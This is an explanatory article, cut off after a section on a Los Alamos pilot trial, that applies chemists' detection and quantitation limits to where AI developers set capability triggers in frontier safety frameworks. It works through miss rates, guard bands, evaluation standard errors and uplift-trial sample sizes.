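# Where to set capability triggers for frontier AI models: detection limits, safety margins and missed thresholds

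## What are a detection limit, a quantitation limit and a capability threshold?

A capability trigger is a test result that commits an AI developer to stronger safeguards. Since 2023, companies building the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models have published policies that contain such triggers. Under such a policy, a developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises tighter security and stricter limits on use once a model has them. A test score depends partly on luck and on which questions the testers happened to ask, so a developer can end up locking down a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one without protection. Where to set the trigger therefore depends partly on measurement error.

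Analytical chemists have worked on a similar question for more than half a century. A laboratory that tests water for lead has to decide from a noisy instrument reading whether lead is present. Chemists have precise names for the levels involved and for the possible errors. Most of these names come from the American chemist Lloyd Currie, who systematized the subject in 1968.

### Blanks, noise and two ways of being wrong

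A blank is a sample known to contain none of the substance the chemist is looking for, such as lead-free water in a test for lead. It would be convenient if instruments always read zero on a blank, but they don't. The electronics, impurities in the reagents and other ingredients of the sample all add some signal, and the amount they add changes from one reading to the next. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities*, wrote the simplest case as a sum:

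signal = blank + (sensitivity × amount) + error

The sensitivity is how much the signal rises for each extra unit of the substance. The error varies from one reading to the next, and this variation is the noise. Chemists express the noise as a standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical reading is from the average.

Since blanks give signals too, a small reading might come from a trace of lead or from water with no lead. The laboratory therefore needs a cut-off, and it can make two kinds of error in applying one. It can declare lead in water that has none (a false alarm, also called a false positive or alpha error), or it can fail to declare lead that is there (a miss, also called a false negative or beta error). Raising the cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The laboratory can reduce both only by making the measurement less noisy.

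### Currie's three levels

In the 1960s chemists had no agreed way of saying what an instrument could detect. Currie, then at the US National Bureau of Standards, found that papers used the same terms for the smallest amount they could detect and the smallest amount they could measure, which are very different quantities. To show the problem, he applied eight common definitions of "detection limit" to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source with a detector of 10% efficiency and a background of 20 counts a minute. The largest answer was nearly 1,000 times the smallest, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short history of Currie's paper from NIST, the bureau's successor.

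Currie separated three questions that the single phrase had covered: whether a signal is there, how likely the laboratory is to detect it, and how big it is.

The critical level is the observed signal above which the laboratory declares the substance present. It depends on how the blank's signal is distributed and on the false alarm rate the laboratory will accept, which Currie set at 5%. At that rate, the critical level for a "well-known" blank, one whose average the laboratory knows almost exactly, is 1.64 standard deviations above that average.

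The detection limit is a true amount of the substance in the sample, not an instrument reading. The laboratory chooses what share of misses it will accept, again usually 5%, and the detection limit is the amount a sample must contain for its reading to exceed the critical level in the other 95% of attempts. This amount is 3.29 standard deviations, twice the critical level, so that a reading that is low by chance will usually still exceed the critical level.

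The quantitation limit (Currie called it the "determination limit") is the smallest true amount that the laboratory can measure with a stated precision. By convention, the noise should be no more than a tenth of the amount, which puts the limit at 10 standard deviations of the noise.

Suppose an instrument's readings on lead-free water, called blanks, have a standard deviation of 1 microgram per litre. The laboratory declares lead present when a sample's reading exceeds the average blank reading by more than 1.64 micrograms per litre. It can then expect to detect lead in 95% of samples that contain 3.29 micrograms per litre. It can measure the amount of lead with reasonable precision only at 10 micrograms per litre or above. All three figures are higher if the laboratory compares each sample with a single blank reading instead of the average, because the noise in that reading adds to the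 noise in the sample's reading.

| Level | What it is | Well-known blank | One blank reading per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level | Observed signal that counts as "present" | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| Detection limit | True amount the laboratory will declare present 95% of the time | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Quantitation limit | True amount the laboratory can measure to within 10% | 10 | 14.1 |

*Multiples of the standard deviation of the blank, for 5% risks of each error.*

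These figures hold only if the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution and the scatter stays the same at every amount. Currie warned against treating them as fixed constants. For example, if the standard deviation grows by 0.04 for each extra unit of the substance, the detection limit becomes 3.52 times the blank's standard deviation and the quantitation limit becomes 16.67 times. The laboratory defines each level by the risk of error or the precision it chooses, and the multiples follow from that choice.

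Chemists compare a measured result with the critical level. The detection limit and the quantitation limit describe the method, and laboratories use them mainly in planning, to decide whether an instrument is good enough to rely on. A reading below the critical level does not show that the substance is absent, a point that matters a good deal for AI. Currie advised laboratories to report the estimate and its uncertainty instead of writing "zero". Ruling something out means showing with stated confidence that the true amount lies below a given level, which takes more than failing to detect it.

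### The usage that survived

Currie (1999), in *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data*, described many years of "conceptual and terminological disarray" before the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) in 1995 and the International Organization for Standardization in 1997 worked out a common position.

A looser definition of the detection limit, the average blank plus three standard deviations, is also still in use. Currie traced the figure to H. Kaiser's work on spectrochemical analysis. Kaiser meant it to measure what a method can detect, but chemists also used it as the cut-off for individual results. That makes the critical level and the detection limit the same, so half of all samples exactly at the limit go undetected. IUPAC's entry for *limit of detection* still has the older form, with the multiple chosen according to the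 confidence the user wants. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) gives drug laboratories both versions. They may use a signal three times the noise, or a formula with 3.3 standard deviations, which is practically Currie's figure. Readers therefore have to find out which definition a writer is using.

Another weakness of using blanks alone is that a laboratory learns its false-alarm rate but gets no direct evidence of how often it misses a substance that is present. *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation* (Armbruster and Pry, 2008) quotes two toxicologists' criticism of the method: "It defines only the ability to measure nothing." The clinical guideline summarised in the paper therefore starts from a limit of blank, which is the average blank plus 1.645 standard deviations and corresponds to Currie's critical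 level. It then adds 1.645 standard deviations of a real low-concentration sample to get the limit of detection. The limit of quantitation is the lowest concentration at which the test also meets preset goals for bias and precision. It may equal the limit of detection or be far above it.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and triggers

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards and to decisions about release. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Anthropic (2026), which develops the model Claude, describes the idea as an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company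 brings in stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

These commitments can be expensive. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Such commitments are also becoming law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

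The capability threshold is the "if" half of the commitment. It is the true level of a dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, weighs two alternatives to capability. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce a risky model with less of it. An estimate of the harm itself, as a probability and a number of deaths, is closest to what people care about, but a new technology has little history on which to base one. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to assess than harm. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey have capability thresholds.

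The threshold that worries developers most often is help with biological weapons. It is generally defined as the point at which a model can significantly help a novice to make such a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on what somebody could do in the world with its help, and no responsible tester can check that by letting somebody try.

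So the developer runs an evaluation, which is a test on tasks that stand in for the real one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this case. Testers can't watch an amateur build the weapon, but they can check whether a model helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on part of the biology. An uplift trial comes somewhat closer to the real task. Experimenters give one group the model's help with a difficult task, give another group none, and compare how far each gets.

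A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers have worked to bring out everything the model can do, by trying different prompts, giving it tools, allowing repeated attempts or training it further. This work is called elicitation. A poorly elicited model will score below its real ability, just as a chemist who dissolves only part of a sample will find too little lead in it, however good the instrument.

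The trigger is the observed result that sets off the safeguards. It may be a test score, a ratio between the two groups in an uplift trial, or a judgement. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), for example, recommends having experts agree on whether the measured capability exceeds the threshold. The threshold is a level of actual capability, while the trigger relies on a measurement of it, which can be wrong. If a developer sets its trigger at 70% on a biology test, a model that scores 66% but could give a novice serious help is a miss. A model that scores 72% but would be of little use to a novice is a false alarm. How often either happens depends on the score's standard error (the typical size of its random error) and on any fault in the test that pushes every score in the same direction.

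### Which result should count?

Chemists usually ask whether a substance is present at all. A capability threshold lies well above zero, so finding some biological knowledge in a model is not alarming by itself. Currie's 1995 paper contains a hypothetical case that fits capability thresholds better than lead in water does. In it, scientists want to use radon, a radioactive gas that escapes from the ground before an earthquake, as a warning. Society chooses the strongest earthquake it can tolerate without warning, based on the losses and not on what the instruments can detect. The warning system is good enough only if the instruments' detection limit corresponds to an earthquake no stronger than the one society chose.

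The radon example has two difficulties. Natural radon levels vary, and this variation may obscure the signal more than the instrument does. The scientists also need a rule for converting an amount of radon into an earthquake magnitude. This second difficulty is much worse for AI, where the test score takes the place of the radon and the capability threshold takes the place of the tolerable earthquake. Seismologists can improve their conversion as earthquakes occur, but a developer cannot acceptably wait for a series of attacks to check its scores against. It also cannot prepare a model of known dangerousness the way a chemist weighs out a sample of known strength.

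Developers already have to decide under these conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its framework for the first time, according to its *Path to Astra*. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had reported that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was substantially uncertain whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". The Frontier Model Forum also lists how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

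A "bigger margin" can mean two opposite things. One developer might require a higher score before acting, to be surer that the danger is real, which produces more misses. Another might act while the score is still well below the dangerous level, which produces fewer misses. In the second case, the trigger sits below the threshold to allow for measurement error, and engineers call the gap between them a guard band. A wider guard band causes more false alarms, which lead to safeguards and delays for models that did not need them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a related practice of "safety buffers", expressed in months or in computing power, which also allow for the progress a model may make between one round of tests and the next.

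## Why is a signal at the limit missed half the time, and does a higher trigger help?

Suppose a laboratory declares lead present whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations above the average blank. A water sample contains just enough lead to raise the average reading by three standard deviations. Normal noise is symmetric, so half the readings on that sample fall below the cut-off, and the laboratory misses the lead half the time. A better instrument would have a smaller standard deviation, so the limit would correspond to less lead, but the laboratory would still miss half the samples that contained that smaller amount.

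An AI developer is in the same position if it decides that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70% and also sets its trigger at 70%. A model whose true score is exactly 70% then has an even chance of passing as safe.

### The miss rate

Call the cut-off c, the true signal μ and the standard deviation of the readings σ. The true signal is the average that the laboratory would get from a great many readings of the same sample, and both c and μ count from the average blank. A miss is a reading below c, so

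miss rate = Φ((c − μ) / σ)

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point measured in standard deviations from the centre. Φ(0) is 50% because half the curve lies below the centre, and Φ(−1.645) is 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of blank readings above the cut-off c, which is 1 − Φ(c/σ).

With a cut-off of 3σ, the laboratory misses a true signal of 3σ in 50% of attempts and one of 4.645σ in 5%. Noise alone would hide a true signal of 10σ only about once in 800 billion attempts, though a real laboratory would miss it far more often because of mistakes such as mislabelled vials.

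The cut-off alone determines the false alarm rate, but the miss rate also depends on how much lead is in the water. Labcompare's *Statistics in the Laboratory*, a column by the chemist Stanley Deming, uses a cut-off of 3.3σ, which gives false alarms on 0.05% of blanks. A sample with a tiny trace of the substance behaves almost like a blank, so the laboratory misses it nearly 99.95% of the time. A test's miss rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated amount of the substance.

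The 50% figure comes from using the same number as both the cut-off and the amount to be detected. The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Detection and Quantitation* (2026), a fact sheet for managers of US military environmental projects, defines its "detection limit" as the smallest amount that a laboratory can tell from a blank with 99% confidence. The laboratory detects that amount half the time. The 99% refers to clean samples, of which 1% give a false alarm, though a reader could easily mistake it for the detection rate.

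The fact sheet therefore gives a second, higher level, the amount that the laboratory will detect 99% of the time. In its worked example, the two levels are 2 and 4 units. A laboratory that detects nothing has to report "less than 4", because it would miss a sample containing 2 units half the time.

Currie's scheme also separates the detection limit from the cut-off, placing it 1.645σ higher so that 5% of samples at the limit are missed. A laboratory using Currie's cut-off misses 5% of samples at 3.3σ, while one using Deming's misses half. Currie noted that Kaiser, whose work led to the three-standard-deviation rule, had also defined a "limit of guarantee for purity" that accounted for misses, but hardly anyone used it.

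### Why do many texts give a false alarm rate of 1%?

By the formula, a cut-off at 3σ gives false alarms on 0.13% of blanks, or about one in 740. Many texts give 1% for what looks like the same rule. The 0.13% figure assumes that the laboratory knows σ exactly, but in practice it has to estimate σ from a few samples.

*Detection Limits and Quantitation Limits* (2008), an appendix to a US Army Corps of Engineers manual, describes the usual American procedure, which comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The laboratory adds a small known amount of the substance to at least seven clean samples, puts each through the whole method, and calculates the standard deviation of the results. For seven samples, it multiplies this by 3.14 to get the cut-off. The multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve because it allows for error in the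 estimated standard deviation. Seven results may agree closely by chance, and the laboratory will then underestimate the noise and set its cut-off too low. If it knew the true standard deviation, σ, it could hold false alarms to 1% with a cut-off of only 2.33σ.

A poor estimate of the noise also affects misses. When the noise is estimated from five readings, Currie's cut-off rises from 1.645 to 2.132 estimated standard deviations, and the detection limit rises from 3.29σ to about 4.07σ. But the laboratory does not know σ, and five readings give only a rough estimate of it. Currie calculated that the laboratory would have to set its detection limit at 9.65 estimated standard deviations to be 95% sure of not understating it.

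The readings are also not always typical. According to EPA's *Method Detection Limit*, many laboratories used to run their samples straight after servicing the instrument, which gave a best-case figure. Since 2016 the procedure has required samples spread over the year and routine blanks. The Army manual adds that laboratories usually estimate the limit using purified water or clean sand, and that the limit could be ten times higher in real soil or groundwater.

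### Does raising the cut-off help?

Measurements become reasonably precise at the quantitation limit, 10σ, but acting only on signals that strong means missing more of the weaker ones, as the table shows.

| Cut-off | False alarms on blanks | Misses at a true 3σ | Misses at a true 4.645σ | Misses at a true 10σ | Misses at a true 20σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645σ | 5% | 8.8% | 0.13% | almost none | almost none |
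| 3σ | 0.13% | 50% | 5% | almost none | almost none |
| 10σ | almost none | almost all | almost all | 50% | almost none |

*Calculated from the miss-rate formula, for normal noise with the same standard deviation at every amount.*

If a laboratory raises its cut-off from 3σ to 10σ, it will miss half the samples whose true signal is 10σ. It will also miss practically every sample at 3σ, where it used to catch half. In return, it eliminates a false alarm that occurred once in 740 blanks. Some manufacturers build a threshold of this kind into their instruments to screen out small signals, and Currie warned that this can severely reduce an instrument's ability to detect them.

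A high cut-off is useful when many tests are run together. Deming's column describes a laboratory that tests each job applicant for ten drugs. If every test had a 5% false alarm rate and the errors were independent, 40% of applicants who took no drugs would fail at least one. To keep that share down to 0.5%, the laboratory needs a false alarm rate of 0.05% on each test, which requires a cut-off of about 3.3σ. A developer that runs many dangerous-capability tests on each model has the same problem. It can reduce false alarms by raising every trigger, but each test will then miss more of the models it was meant to catch.

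The distance from the cut-off up to the dangerous amount protects the public, and raising the cut-off shortens it. In the last column of the table, where the dangerous amount is 20σ, a cut-off at 10σ misses almost nothing. The idea of a safe "quantitation margin" comes from this result, but the cut-offs at 1.645σ and 3σ don't miss anything there either.

The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup tells environmental projects to find a laboratory whose quantitation limit is 3 to 10 times lower than the level at which the project must act. In its example, the quantitation limit is 10 units and the action level is 30. Even if the standard deviation at 30 units were as large as 3 units, a reading would have to be nearly seven standard deviations too low to fall below 10.

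If no laboratory can measure that finely, the fact sheet's options include improving the method, accepting more uncertainty and raising the action level. Raising the action level lets existing methods meet the requirement, but the contaminant is as harmful as before, so the change is justified only if the old level was stricter than necessary. Similarly, noisy tests don't justify raising an AI developer's capability threshold, because the quality of a test doesn't affect how much a model can help an attacker. The developer can only move the trigger or make the test more precise.

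### Is there any effect, or is there too much?

So far the comparison has been with a blank, to test whether a sample contains any lead. An uplift trial can test for any effect in the same way, because people with a useless model's help should do no better than people without it. But a developer has to compare a test score with a threshold well above zero.

*Decision limit and Detection capability*, part of a University of Tartu online course, explains that a food-testing laboratory calculates its cut-off and its detection limit around zero when testing whether a substance is present. If the law permits a certain amount, the laboratory calculates them around that amount instead.

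The two questions also call for different starting assumptions. EPA's *Measurement Quality Objectives for Method Uncertainty and Detection and Quantification Capability* (2015), written for laboratories that measure radioactivity, points out that no measurement can show an amount to be exactly zero. So when any amount matters, analysts have to presume that the substance is absent until the data show otherwise. When the limit is above zero, they can choose where to place the burden of proof, and most often they presume that the sample exceeds the limit until the data show that it doesn't.

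Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by 20 percentage points, and a trial measures this uplift with a standard error of 10 points. The measured uplift must be more than 16.5 points to show at the usual 5% level that the model helps at all, and less than 3.5 points to rule out a 20-point effect with the same confidence. If the trial measures 10 points, the developer can truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift". But a model that really added 20 points would produce a result of 10 or lower about one time in six, which is far too often to dismiss the danger.

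If a larger trial, with a standard error of 4 points, gave the same 10-point result, the developer could conclude that the model helps, but not by a dangerous amount. The result would be above 6.6 points, the cut-off for showing some effect, and below 13.4 points, the cut-off for ruling out a dangerous one.

In a noisier trial, the measured effect must be larger to show that there is any effect, and smaller to rule out a dangerous one. A developer that tests only for significance therefore gets a more lenient trigger by running a noisier trial.

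The two cut-offs coincide when the dangerous effect is 3.29 standard errors, which is Currie's detection limit. EPA makes the same connection for radioactivity. If a laboratory must reliably distinguish a given limit from zero, its measurements must be precise enough that its detection limit is no higher than that limit.

### The guard band

A developer that wants few misses at a non-zero threshold has to act before the score reaches it:

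trigger = threshold − z × standard error

The guard band is the distance z × standard error. For a model exactly at the threshold, the miss rate is Φ(−z), so it depends only on z. The miss rate is lower for models further above the threshold. The formula requires the threshold and the standard error to be in the same units, so the developer must already have decided what score corresponds to the dangerous capability. In the table below, that score is 70% and the standard error is 3 points.

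| Miss rate at the threshold | z | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 70.0% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 67.5% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 66.2% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 65.1% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 63.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 60.7% |

Which row to choose depends on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm.

Setting the trigger above the threshold instead, at 75%, would miss 95% of models at the threshold, compared with 5% for a trigger at 65%. A developer using either trigger could describe its policy as having a five-point margin.

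Industrial inspectors have separate names for these policies. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines "guarded acceptance" as passing an item only if it measures comfortably inside the limit, and "guarded rejection" as failing it only if it measures clearly outside. According to the guide, the chance of a wrong decision close to the limit can be as high as 50% without a guard band in either direction.

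Guarded rejection suits cases where acting on a false alarm would wrong somebody. The guide's example is a speed camera with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should ticket only readings of about 107 km/h or more. A driver doing a steady 105 km/h will then avoid a ticket roughly four times in five. Most people would accept that, because letting one speeding driver off does limited harm, while fining an innocent driver is unjust.

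An international standard cited in the guide takes the opposite approach for manufactured parts. By default, it sets a guard band of two standard uncertainties inside the limit, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a part at or below 2.3%. A dangerous model released without safeguards is much more like a faulty part than a speeding driver.

The guide also uses "false positive" for a faulty item that passes inspection, which chemists would call a false negative. EPA avoids both terms because their meanings swap when the starting presumption is that the sample is over the limit.

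The share of dangerous models among those a developer clears depends on the mix of models tested, so a 5% miss rate at the threshold does not make that share 5%. In an example from the OIML guide, a factory makes 100 resistors, of which 10 are out of specification, and inspects them with a small guard band. It accepts 84 resistors, including one of the 10 bad ones, so about 1% of those it sells are faulty. It also throws away 7 good ones. The faulty share is this low because most of the resistors were good to begin with. A developer whose models were all close to the threshold could not count on a similar result.

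Guard bands allow only for random error. The calculation in EPA's guidance assumes that the laboratory has corrected any known bias and that little remains. If poor elicitation takes five points off every score, a model at the 70% threshold will average 65%, and a trigger at 65% will miss it half the time.

The other limitation is the number of false alarms. With the trigger at 65%, a model whose true score is 65% sets it off half the time, although it is five points short of the threshold. Only at a true score of about 60% does the false alarm rate fall to 5%. EPA calls such an interval the "gray region", and gives a rule for how precise a measurement must be to keep it narrow:

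standard error ≤ width of gray region / (z for misses + z for false alarms)

In its example, the limit is 1 becquerel per litre (a unit of radioactivity) and the laboratory wants to clear most samples at half that level. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the standard error can be at most 0.17 becquerels per litre. By the same rule, a developer that wanted to catch 95% of models at 70% and clear 95% of those at 65% would need a test with a standard error of at most 1.5 points.

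## How large is the random error in an evaluation score?

A test needs about 930 questions to have a standard error of 1.5 points at a score of 70%, even if chance is the only source of error. Many tests are shorter. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, uses chemistry and biology question sets with a little over 280 questions each. At the same score, the standard error for a set of that size is about 2.7 points.

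These figures come from a formula that uses only the score and the number of questions. The formula works only if the random errors on different questions are independent, which depends on what causes them.

### Where chance enters a score

The questions on a test are a sample of those a developer could have asked. If a developer tests a model on 100 virology questions out of thousands of possible ones, a different 100 would have included a few more, or a few fewer, that the model could answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. (An LLM is a large language model.) It affects the score even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

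Most language models choose their words partly at random, so they may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, which Wang calls prediction noise. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for comparing evaluation results, warns that scores from two runs of the same model may differ by more than the published scores of two competing models. *MARO* (2026), a paper on answering questions about Korean policy reports, cites earlier work in which outputs varied between runs even under settings meant to prevent this, and the variation could change how models ranked.

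The answers also have to be graded. This is easy for multiple choice, but grading a laboratory plan takes judgement, and testers often leave it to another language model. UK AISI has models grade experimental protocols from 1 to 10, and treats anything below 5 as unworkable. *MARO* also notes that a grading model may change its grade when asked about the same answer again. If these grading errors are independent, they need no separate error term, because a grade that is too high by chance affects the score in the same way as an answer that is right by chance. But if a grader is strict with a whole batch, every score in the batch falls.

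Training also adds random variation to scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures it by training the same model several times from different random starting points and comparing the final scores. A developer that tests the exact model it will release can ignore this variation, since any ability the model gained by luck is real. The variation matters when the developer tests an earlier snapshot and assumes the finished model would score the same.

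### The binomial standard error

If graders mark every answer right or wrong and the questions are independent, the score behaves like the share of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. Its standard error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 100 questions, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

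Chemists have to run blanks to measure an instrument's noise, but the standard error of an evaluation score can be calculated from the score and the number of questions. It changes with the score, whereas in Currie's simplest case the noise is the same whatever the amount of substance. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a score of 50%, 3 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. A guard band depends on the standard error at the threshold, which a developer can calculate before running any tests.

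The formula can mislead badly when a score is near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model fails all ten tasks in a test of hacking skills. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, which implies there is no uncertainty. But a model that can do 26% of such tasks would still fail ten in a row about one time in twenty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the usual error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because they tend to greatly understate the uncertainty. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which lets statisticians treat the average of many results as normally distributed.) Their warning is about small, specialised tests, which many tests of dangerous capabilities are. For a short test, it is better to calculate the uncertainty directly from the binomial distribution, as in the hacking example.

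Evaluation scores are often reported without error bars. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test. When developers do include error bars, they often don't say what the bars represent. A bar of ±4.9 points might be one standard error or a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a reader who mistakes a standard error for an interval will make the guard band about half as wide as it should be.

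### Asking the same question again

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the error into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance of the answers to one question) / n

Asking a model each question several times averages out the variation in its answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, gives an example in which the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. A third of the variance (the square of the standard error) then comes from the choice of questions and two-thirds from the model's changing answers. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On a 100-question test of this kind with a score of 50%, the standard error falls from 5 points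 to 3.5 with four answers per question, and it can never go below 2.9.

UK AISI generally repeats each task ten times per model. In Miller's example, ten answers to each of 100 questions would give a standard error of 3.2 points. An analyst who treated the 1,000 answers as separate questions would get 1.6 points, half the correct figure.

Miller shows that lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, can make the error in its score harder to reduce. At zero temperature the model gives its most likely answer every time. In another of the paper's examples, answers to the same question therefore stop varying, but the variance between questions triples. The total error for a single run stays the same, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it. Changing the temperature can also shift the average score.

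Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that when two models answered the same questions, the noise from variation in each model's answers to the same question was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for a simple comparison to be significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points, because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other.

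This helps a developer show that a new model is no more capable than an older one it has already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes such comparisons as common practice. With a fixed threshold such as 60%, however, there is no second model to compare against, so the random error from the choice of questions does not cancel out.

### Questions that rise and fall together

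A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong, so the dozen questions contain less information than a dozen unrelated ones. Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors for this problem, and Miller applied them to AI evaluations:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all such pairs, counting each in both orders. When a model does better than its average on both questions, or worse on both, the product is positive and the error grows. The products roughly cancel if results within a group are unrelated, leaving the ordinary standard error.

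| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

*Standard errors in points, calculated by Miller from the results of Anthropic models.*

Making up for an error three times as large takes nine times as many questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H also groups its questions by passage, but correcting for this raises the error by only 10%. A developer therefore has to calculate the ratio for its own test instead of using one from another test.

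A biology test could easily have the same structure, with many questions about each of a few experiments. If a test had 20 questions on each of five experiments, a correlation of 0.42 between results on questions about the same experiment would triple the standard error.

### Placing a trigger below 60%

Suppose a developer decides that its capability threshold corresponds to a score of 60% on a test of 100 independent questions. A trigger at 60% would miss half the models that are exactly at the threshold. To miss only about 5% of them, the developer would have to lower the trigger by 1.645 standard errors, to 52%.

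| Test | Standard error at 60% | Trigger for 5% misses | Chance that a model truly at 50% sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent questions | 4.9 points | 52% | about 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 independent questions | 1.5 points | 57.5% | about 1 in a million |
| 100 questions, error tripled by clustering | 14.7 points | 36% | about 4 in 5 |

*Calculated from the binomial formula and the normal approximation.*

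A trigger at 52% produces many false alarms. A model with a true score of 50% is ten points below the threshold, but it sets off the safeguards about a third of the time. The developer can clear a model 95% of the time only if its true score is 44% or lower. With 1,000 questions, that limit rises to 55%, so only models within five points of the threshold get an unreliable result.

Clustering makes the short test nearly useless for clearing models, because most models at 50% set off the lowered trigger of 36%. A developer that overlooked the clustering and left the trigger at 52% would get fewer false alarms, but it would miss 29% of models at the threshold while believing that it missed 5%.

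More questions reduce only the random part of the error, not the loss from poor elicitation.

### How many people does an uplift trial need?

In an uplift trial, the sample consists of people, who are much harder to find than questions. If each person either completes the task or doesn't, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without the model and n is the number of people in each group.

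Suppose a trial has ten people per group, about the size of the groups in Anthropic's own trial of Claude Opus 4, and 25% of people succeed without help. If the model doesn't help, both groups have a 25% success rate, and the standard error of the difference is 19 percentage points. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the measured difference must exceed 32 points, which corresponds to Currie's critical level. The detection limit, the true effect that the trial would detect 95% of the time, is about 60 points, so the model would have to raise novices' success rate from 25% to about 85%. If it only doubled their success rate to 50%, the trial would miss the effect more often than not.

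| People per group | Measured difference that counts as an effect | True difference detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 points | 61 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 30 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 21 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 9 points |

*For a 25% success rate without the model and a 5% false alarm rate, using the normal approximation.*

For groups of ten, the normal curve is only a rough approximation, and the exact test that statisticians use for small samples is stricter. If two of the ten people without the model succeed, at least seven of the ten with it must succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

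A trial's statistical power is the chance that it would detect a real effect of a given size, or 100% minus the miss rate. The Frontier Model Forum recommends enough power "to detect meaningful effects", so a developer has to decide how large an effect would be dangerous before recruiting anyone. If a 20-point effect would be dangerous, even 100 people per group are slightly too few.

### Novices in the laboratory

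Few researchers have published controlled trials in which novices did hands-on biology with and without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory before. They were given the routine task of getting bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five people had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, against one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had succeeded.

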